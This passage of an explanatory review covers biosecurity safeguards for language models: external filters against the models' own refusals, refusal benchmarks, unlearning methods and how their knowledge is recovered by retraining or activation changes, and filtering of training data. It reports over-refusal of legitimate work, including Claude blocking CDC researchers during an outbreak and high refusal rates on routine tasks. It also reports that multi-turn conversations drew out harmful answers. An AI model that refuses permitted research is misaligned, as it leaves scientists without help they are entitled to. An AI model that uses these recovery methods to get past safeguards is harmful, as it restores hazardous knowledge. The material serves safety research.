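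Filters could also give a small model a higher score than a larger, more knowledgeable model in the same family if the test marks blocked answers as wrong. Eight of the Claude Opus and Sonnet configurations refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this difference to Anthropic's policy of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models.

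### Blocks by the service and refusals by the model

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate blocks by external filters from the model's own refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard, and tested 16 combinations of model and agent software with three attempts at each task. Service-level filters return a recognisable message or code, so the team could count those blocks with a program and use another model to look for refusals in the remaining attempts.

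In most combinations, the filter stopped more tasks than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined 4%, or about 7% of those that reached it. The model might also have declined many of the tasks that the filter blocked, so these rates don't show that it was ten times more permissive than the filter.

When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each routine task was acceptable rather than do it, the filter again blocked 40% of the tasks. The model rejected another 20%, a third of those that reached it. The framing of the request therefore strongly affected the model's own refusal rate but not the filter's.

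These blocks can also affect tests of knowledge. Models themselves rarely refuse WMDP's mostly harmless questions, but a service that blocks 40% of routine biology tasks may block some of those questions. GPT-5.5 could have completed at most 56% of the routine tasks, however good it was at biology, because the other 44% were blocked or otherwise stopped.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence about where refusals come from. It includes 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one about a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. Across 19 models, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

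Claude models refused far more than most, and 99.8% of their 2,223 refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the service was sending a few standard messages. They say they cannot separate the effects of the model's training from those of Anthropic's filters, and attribute the result to the whole route by which users reach the model. The code is also broad enough to cover most refusals a model might write itself.

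In a smaller experiment, they found stronger evidence for a filter. They gave every model 15 openly harmful prompts, five times each. All four Claude models refused every time, and all 300 refusals were service-level blocks. In another check, on five models, they varied the background instructions before each question. The refusal rates of the other companies' models changed by 27 to 87 percentage points. The Claude models still refused all of the riskier prompts, as expected if a filter was judging the request separately.

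The two papers differ over what triggers a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues attribute refusals to wording, because models that refused routine tasks more often also tended to refuse hazardous ones more often (the correlation was 0.91). Weidener and colleagues found that the kind of task matters too. Even for harmless human proteins, Claude models refused 84% of requests to design enzymes but only 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure. A filter that reacted only to the names of pathogens would treat both kinds of request alike. But Weidener and colleagues did not directly test the effect of particular words, so they couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that keywords triggered the refusals.

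The results for Kimi K2.6 are a good reason not to treat a refusal rate as a fixed property of a model. It refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. The prompts and instructions differed, which may explain some of the difference. The model's weights are also public, so companies can host it with different filters.

### Harmful answers and blocked research

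In July 2026, Digital Trends relayed a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Cisco, a technology company, had obtained potentially dangerous biological answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. A harmful answer reaches the user only if every active safeguard fails to stop it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the refusal training was weak, whether a filter missed the exchange, or whether the service was running a suitable filter.

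*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a case of the opposite error, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A service can refuse legitimate public-health work and still give harmful answers to a persistent user, because the two kinds of request may differ greatly in the features a filter detects.

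Biologists also meet such blocks in less urgent work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using leading models in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle co-wrote BioSecBench-Refusal, so his complaint isn't independent of its findings, but they do support him. Nearly every combination in that test refused routine tasks more often than the tasks with a concealed hazard.

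Stricter safeguards don't always block more risky requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of RefusalBench's harmless prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%, but both refused all of the riskiest prompts. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J to measure how well a model separates the two groups. J is the share of the riskiest prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones, and it fell from 0.667 to 0.234 between the two versions. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it refused fewer of the riskiest prompts. But J counts every refusal of those prompts as correct, even though they describe plausible research. A developer that is more worried about misuse than about lost research could reasonably accept a lower J.

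Some wrongful blocks are unavoidable because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. It blocks about 48 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Many of these will come from biologists and chemists, whose questions most resemble the harmful ones.

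A strict filter also protects only the service that runs it. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, although Marshall and colleagues did not check how accurate or useful the answers were. On one dangerous topic, most of the 52 models answered every prompt, so a user would not always need to switch between services with different safeguards.

Marshall and colleagues recommend that services continue to block the 249 most dangerous prompts for nearly everyone but answer the other 149 for verified scientists. This would hinder research less, if services could reliably verify users' identities. The same model could then score low when tested through an ordinary account and much higher through a verified one.

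## Unlearning: removal or suppression

Developers use unlearning so that someone who gets past a model's other safeguards finds nothing useful. But most of the methods that researchers have examined closely leave much of the targeted knowledge in the weights and only make it harder to reach.

### Two standards for unlearning

Unlearning meets a weak standard if the model does about as badly on the relevant questions as a model that never learned the material. A stronger standard requires that nobody can recover the knowledge from the weights.

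Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the stronger standard an exact definition. Take a fact that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine a second model trained in a world where it is 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights of the two models should not differ in any way that depends on the answer. In symbols:

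I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the answer. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

A low test score cannot establish that unlearning removed knowledge, because it measures only the model's output. If some layers retrieve a fact and later layers turn it into an answer, damage to the later layers can lower the score as much as losing the fact would. Deeb and Roger demonstrated this by teaching a model the birth years of invented people, training only the first half of its layers until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them had not changed. The model still got 82% of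 the other birth years right.

### The method published with WMDP

The WMDP paper introduced both the test and an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU works on the model's activations, the values that each layer computes and passes to the next.

RMU uses two collections of text. The "forget" text covers the hazardous topics and comes from biology papers and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The "retain" text comes from Wikipedia. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, picks one layer, and chooses a random direction u for that layer's activations.

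Training then lowers two quantities at once, averaged over the tokens t in each collection:

forget loss = ‖updated(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖updated(t) − frozen(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here updated(t) and frozen(t) are the activations of the two copies at the chosen layer. The forget loss pushes the activations for hazardous text towards the random direction, and the number c makes them unusually large. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original ones, and α sets the weight of this loss. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. When the model reads about a hazardous topic, the later layers receive large activations that they can't process properly.

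An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered the model's activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues later found that the direction made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations larger. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of a topic rather than returning the model to its state before it learned about the topic.

Their 2024 results, on models that are now old, looked impressive:

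| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

After unlearning, Yi-34B kept only about 11% of its biosecurity performance, corrected for guessing, and lost little general knowledge. It lost much more knowledge in subjects close to the hazardous ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology and from 84% to 46% in computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

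When the Center for AI Safety announced the method, Li and colleagues claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". They had some evidence. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. An automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. However, they tried the attack on just one prompt in each field, and a probe can miss knowledge that is in the weights if the activations no longer reflect it.

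The full paper is more cautious. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. They also found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget text restored its WMDP score. But that text covers the same subject as the questions, so the fine-tuning may have retaught the model the material.

Arditi and Chughtai avoided this ambiguity in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* by studying RMU without any retraining. They report that the method works mostly by flooding the model's internal state with "junk" on hazardous topics. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again on those topics and restored a significant part, but not all, of the knowledge. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically that this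 kind of disturbance makes a model less confident about its next token, which would help explain why scores on a multiple-choice test fall towards chance.

The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an attempt to recover knowledge from several unlearned models by interfering with refusal. The experiment worked properly in only one of them, a newer variant of RMU, and no knowledge returned. This suggests that unlearning and refusal are separate mechanisms in that model and that its low scores are not just refusals, though other recovery methods might still work.

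### The independent-facts test

Deeb and Roger's main contribution is a way to retrain a model without teaching it the answers to the test. They start with a set of independent facts. Knowing the year of one historical event, for example, doesn't usually help anyone guess the year of an unrelated one. They apply unlearning to all of the facts, then retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest.

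If the retrained model can answer questions about facts that were not in the retraining data, it cannot have learned them there, and it could not have guessed them from the facts it did see. The information must have survived in the weights, so unlearning had suppressed it rather than removed it. Retraining probably brings it back because unlearning affected the facts in the retraining data and the facts left out of it in a similar way, so undoing the effect on the first group largely undoes it on the second.

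Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and divided each set of facts into five groups of 157. They retrained the model on four groups, or 628 facts, and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different group held out. Three of the sets contained facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or tested skills. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that trains the model to make the forget text less probable and one that trains it on wrong answers.

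They then calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For all three methods and all three sets, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's general accuracy by no more than 5%. The rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would give a corrected rate of (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81%, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

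Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the event years. They also recovered most of the accuracy that the RMU model released by Li and colleagues had lost.

Two checks suggest that the test measures whether facts remain in the weights. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83% in the model with the deliberately hidden birthdays, which were certainly still in its weights. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached only 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so the facts used for retraining were of very little help in guessing the others.

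The test can also produce a low recovery rate. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then used unlearning to remove them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so little of the knowledge can have returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse, which fits Jain and colleagues' work on wrappers. Although Deeb and Roger used only one such dataset, researchers who test an unlearning method on freshly taught facts may well overestimate how well it would work on the weapons-related knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining.

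If the held-out facts return, the test shows that they were still in the weights, but if they don't, it can't show that they were removed. They may be gone, or the method may have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, so that undoing one change leaves the others in place. The test also needs separate facts, which makes it a poor fit for skills such as programming. This is a serious gap in cybersecurity, where much of the danger comes from a model's skills.

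### A near-chance score with unchanged weights

Researchers needed indirect evidence to show that RMU leaves knowledge behind. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that lowers a model's score by altering its activations while it runs. Because this method never changes the weights, no such evidence is needed to show that the knowledge remains.

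They first sort the forget text into topics. For each topic, they record the model's average activations at an early layer and subtract the part that these share with ordinary text. The result is a direction v that represents the topic. When a question arrives, a small separate model compares it with the stored topics. If the question isn't similar enough to any of them, the main model answers as usual. If it is, the system changes the activations h at that layer:

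new activations = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

Subtracting αv turns the activations away from the topic, and α controls how far. The rest of the formula restores their original length, so later layers receive activations of normal size.

Unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Guessing on a test of about 2,000 questions usually scores within 2 points of 25%, so 26.47% is hard to distinguish from the score of a model that knows nothing about the subject.

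The result is a counterexample to the argument that a model scoring near chance must lack the knowledge. This model scored near chance with the same weights as the model that scored 43.10%, so recovering the knowledge doesn't require retraining. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the forgotten content stays in the weights and that anyone with access to them has the original model.

An evaluator can get around a refusal by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, but this does not get around redirection, which changes the calculation that produces those probabilities. Turani and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a test about invented authors. On a scale where a higher score means more forgetting, redirection scored 0.68, while using the same topic detector to add an instruction to refuse scored 0.13. With redirection, an evaluator using a hosted model would also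 see only wrong answers, without the error code or standard refusal that reveals many external filters.

Redirection can still leave evidence of what a model was trained on. Turani and colleagues ran five tests that try to detect whether a particular text was in the training data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores on four of them fell from about 1 to about 0.25. Because that is well below chance, someone who knew about the defence could reverse the verdicts and score about 0.75. The topic detector caught 86% of questions about the authors the model was meant to forget, and 74% when the researchers disguised the questions using known methods. The questions it missed went to the unmodified model.

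Many small models score near 25% because they never learned the material, so hidden knowledge isn't the most likely explanation for every score that low. There wasn't much knowledge to hide in Zephyr-7B either, since its original score was only 18 points above chance.

### Erasure meant to survive retraining

Some researchers have responded by designing methods that are harder to reverse. In September 2026, Jiaqing Li, Yuxi Li and colleagues proposed one called FDCU in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They argue that older methods fail because they leave the parameters that produce a dangerous answer largely intact and train other parameters, which had played no part in the answer, to suppress it. In their account, later training easily disrupts this suppression, and the answer comes back.

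FDCU is supposed to close off this shortcut. For each parameter, it estimates

A = θ × (the gradient of log p(answer) with respect to θ)

where θ is the parameter's value. If A is positive, the parameter was helping to produce the answer, and FDCU allows unlearning to change it. If A is zero or negative, FDCU shrinks the change to 1/(1 + β) of its size. With β at 20, the value they settled on, that is about 5%. A second restriction protects parameters that matter for general knowledge.

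To test FDCU, they retrained the unlearned models on a random 20% of the forget text. The results for Llama 3 8B show how much returned with each method:

| Method | Biosecurity, after unlearning → after retraining | Cybersecurity, after unlearning → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% → 52.4% | 35.4% → 59.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% → 41.2% | 27.2% → 38.5% |
| SSIUU | 33.5% → 35.2% | 33.2% → 35.6% |
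| CIR | 32.4% → 33.4% | 27.9% → 27.1% |
| FDCU | 31.9% → 32.5% | 27.3% → 27.4% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the text it is meant to forget less probable, did badly. FDCU's scores barely changed, and on two Qwen models they rose by no more than 1.2 points. FDCU is a real improvement on older methods such as gradient ascent, but only a tiny one on CIR, whose training objective it borrows. CIR did slightly better than FDCU on the cybersecurity questions when both were tested on Llama after retraining.

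The best evidence for the suppressor explanation comes from a different experiment, on refusing harmful requests. After unlearning, the smaller Qwen model refused about 91% of the requests both with and without the restriction on suppressors. After retraining, it refused 88.6% with the restriction and 81.2% without it. The restriction therefore made the safeguard more resistant to retraining, as Jiaqing Li and colleagues predicted. They did not report the same comparison for WMDP.

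It is still uncertain whether FDCU erases knowledge or only suppresses it more firmly. The retraining was fairly light, because it trained a small add-on to the model and left the existing weights unchanged. When Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an older method designed to resist fine-tuning, they recovered the information after a longer search for suitable training settings. The tests by FDCU's designers included neither such a search nor a comparison with a model that never learned the material.

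The table's 59.6% for gradient ascent is also oddly high, since GPT-4, a much more capable model, scored 55.3% when the WMDP developers tested it in 2024. The retraining may have taught the model something new, or the two teams may have scored the test differently. Without the original models' WMDP scores, it is impossible to calculate what share of the lost performance came back for any of the methods.

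### The case for suppression

Defenders of unlearning can accept nearly all of this and still argue that unlearning is worth doing. Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models, whose users can't retrain the weights directly. A developer that sells fine-tuning can reapply unlearning after a customer has fine-tuned the model and before the altered version goes into service. A user who gets past the refusals would then face a second obstacle. Li and colleagues argue that this makes misuse harder and so reduces the number of people able to do serious harm.

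Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they worry that researchers overestimate how hard it is to reach. They point out that RMU held up well against many automated attacks, but another team got past it with handwritten ones. A developer who relies on suppression therefore needs to test it against skilled human attackers, and to keep testing it after release.

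The argument is much weaker for open-weight models. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the missing knowledge by retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 628 facts, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in pretraining. Retraining still requires some skill and a suitable set of facts, which would stop many casual users until someone publishes a restored model. Li and colleagues admit that malicious users could "trivially" put unlearned information back into a model whose weights are public.

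Suppression also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, as the fall in Yi-34B's virology score shows. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved virologists and security professionals access to the original model while everyone else gets the unlearned one. That seems sensible for a hosted service, but the developer must then keep a copy with all the knowledge intact, and a low score on the public version is no guide to what would happen if that copy leaked.

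## Leaving weapons-related data out of training

Data filtering avoids the main weakness of unlearning, because knowledge that a model never learned can't be left behind in its weights. A low score can then mean that the model doesn't know the answers. But filters miss some weapons-related data, and anyone with the right documents can teach the model what was left out.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that most leading developers do some basic filtering. Developers disclose little about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looked at several companies' statements and found no precise account of what the company had removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked. The useful evidence comes from experiments where researchers train models from scratch with and without weapons-related data.

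### How filtering works

To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues used a collection from the makers of WMDP, with 24,453 papers on dual-use biology and 66,360 on biology in general. A language model extracted technical terms from the dual-use papers and then checked each term for relevance. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Software then searched about 410 million web documents and flagged any that contained at least two of these terms.

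Searching for keywords takes little computation, but it doesn't distinguish a technical paper from a school lesson that uses the same vocabulary. In the fuller version of the method, a classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is relevant to weapons. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless science.

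The developer then replaces the filtered-out text with other text, to keep the amount of training data the same, and starts pretraining. The most thorough version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computing that O'Brien and colleagues needed for one model. Training is the main expense, and their contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. A developer who later finds a gap in the filter has to retrain the model or use another safeguard.

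The word list had a recall of 98%, meaning that it caught 98% of the relevant documents, and a precision of 44%, meaning that 44% of the documents it caught were relevant. More than a third of the documents in that test set were relevant. Relevant documents are much rarer on the web, so the list's precision there must be lower. The list alone flagged 8.42% of the web documents, while the list followed by a classifier with a 50% threshold flagged 0.94%. If the second figure is close to the true share of relevant documents, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the list flagged were harmless.

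On the same assumption, the list missed about 70,000 relevant documents, almost three times the number of papers it was built from. Many of these probably mention the subject only in passing, but language models can learn from brief mentions. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A filter that catches 98% of relevant documents will probably remove every copy of a fact that appears in two or three of them, but not of one that appears in thousands. Filtering should therefore work best on specialised knowledge that few documents contain.

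### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had linked to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a medium-sized model, filtering cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance fell by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

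The starting margin was very small. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the unfiltered model did worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of biology. Chen and colleagues also give each score as plus or minus 0.4 points, and if those are standard errors, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. They chose their threshold after seeing results for a range of them, which may slightly exaggerate the reduction. The experiment is decent evidence that filtering lowers the score, but it provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise have a lot of dangerous knowledge.

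Chen and colleagues compared six methods of recognising dangerous documents. The best was a large model working from written instructions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. A small classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues tried using it as a second check after the small one. The resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect this was because an AI model had written the documents in the classifier test, and those documents differed too much from real training data. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data and test it to show that a filter works, because the classifier's accuracy isn't enough evidence.

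At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or school and university science. Stricter thresholds mainly damaged chemistry and biology. They did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge, which they listed as future work.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested that. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more questions and answers. Their "strong" filter used only the word list in both stages and removed 8.42% of documents in the first and 9.36% in the second. Their "weak" filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second it removed only the flagged documents that the classifier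 also marked as relevant, which were 4.96% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a serious flaw in WMDP. Three larger models all answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly when shown only the four options. The researchers therefore reported results without those questions. They also added a harder format, which never shows the options together and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

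| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Only the 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answers were scored separately. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, even with the guessable questions removed. Some of that margin is probably real knowledge that got past the filter or that the models worked out from permitted biology. Some may come from clues in the options that the three larger models did not all detect. The filtered models also did much worse than the unfiltered model on the guessable questions,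 so spotting the odd answer out apparently takes some familiarity with the subject.

The loss of general knowledge looks small, at 1.7 points for the strong filter and almost nothing for the weak one. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model could lose most of its virology without much change in the average. When O'Brien and colleagues checked harmless biology separately, they used the high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap too much with WMDP. That is a reasonable way to define what a filter should preserve, but it means their figures don't measure how much a virologist would lose.

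A real developer's filter might work less well than this one, whose word list came from a collection that includes papers the test questions were based on. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of actual weapons would have to define the hazard without such a closely matched source.

### Hostile and harmless retraining

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, one of the most durable safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons to the model to keep activations for ordinary text unchanged and to turn activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. As with RMU, later layers then can't use the hazardous activations. When the researchers simply asked the questions, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and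 slightly worse when they scored the answers separately.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 dual-use papers. Each run went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two trained only a small add-on. The test was demanding because the papers include sources of the test questions. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning far better than the model with circuit breaking, and the researchers describe them as resistant throughout the attack. They report that others had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

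The most telling result came when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles instead of the dual-use papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the biology score recovered, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Both kinds of model were trained on the same articles, so the articles can't have supplied the biology knowledge. The model with circuit breaking must have had it already, while the filtered models had little of it to recover.

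Filtering did worse against another kind of attack, which altered a model's activations but not its weights. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. It failed when the researchers scored each answer separately, so they suspect that it taught the models to guess better. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking held up better than models with either one alone.

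O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about the same topics. They had a language model rewrite the dual-use papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the results into the second stage of training. At best, this slightly slowed hostile fine-tuning, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

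Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that answering a technical question takes precise information from a small number of documents, while being rude or complying with a harmful request takes nothing so specific. If they are right, filtering can lower a model's knowledge score without changing how often it complies with harmful requests. Their experiments covered only biology, so they don't show whether filtering would work for cybersecurity skills.

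### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of the dual-use papers. They asked each question both without the summary ("closed-book") and with the summary in the prompt ("open-book"). The filtered models had lost the facts, but they did well on the open-book questions because they could still read the summaries.

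Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how the model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breaking, including those also trained on filtered data, mostly failed to use the summaries. But every defence, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models on the dual-use papers and supplied the summaries.

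O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right document can read it without a model. This argument applied better to the chatbots of 2025 than to current AI agents, which can search for documents themselves, compare them and work for hours. It also assumes that the person understands the document, but a novice may get little from a specialist paper until a model explains it.

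The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use documents in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model that had never learned the material. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because users can give the model any document they like. A low closed-book score therefore doesn't measure what a filtered model can do with a search tool and relevant documents.

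### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are a problem. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens and kept the rest of each document in the training data. Their software marks the unwanted words, and the model either reads them without learning to predict them or sees a blank marker in their place.

The researchers' models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small for a useful test of dangerous knowledge, so they filtered out medicine instead and tried to keep biology. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the models trained with blanks in place of the filtered tokens scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered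 model in biology and no worse in other subjects. On common health questions, they gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford express this as a slowdown, which is the filtered model's computing divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with blanked-out tokens. The second figure needs some caution because it probably comes from extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained. By the usual rule for models trained this way, their largest model took only roughly 900 times as much computing as their smallest.

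The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to restore, so Rathi and Radford tested that by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the blanking out of tokens took 13 times as many as RMU.

Rathi and Radford also found, unexpectedly, that removing a subject from training can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. The model trained with blanks learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents learned less well and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the task is easy for the model trained with blanks because it only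 has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model that refuses a question may therefore lack the knowledge to answer it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text but also used it in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent, which made the removed text less probable under the model. Gradient ascent did badly as a method of unlearning. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

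| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining made filtering about 20 times harder to undo, raising the training required from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. It had almost no effect on general text and caused a slightly larger loss in biology. The advantage grew with model size, which is promising, but all of these amounts of training are tiny. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a single modern AI chip could train on 2.09 million tokens in less than a minute and on 0.10 million in about two seconds.

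The gap between Glarou and Jaggi's two seconds and O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps makes sense given what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts the text of medical papers, which depends heavily on style and common vocabulary. Their 100,000 tokens amount to about 16 papers, at the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' collection. That is enough to teach a model how medical researchers write, but too little to contain the medical knowledge in a fifth of a training set. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which a model has to learn more or less one at a time. Their measure is more relevant to weapons-related knowledge.

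### Viruses in protein and genome models

Some biological AI models learn from sequences instead of prose. A protein language model such as Meta's ESM-2 learns to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It can then estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and filtering the training data has been the main safeguard.

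The most thorough test is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026. The team, which included several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with the ESM-2 design, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the sequences. Narrower filters removed only viral proteins, or only those from certain groups of viruses.

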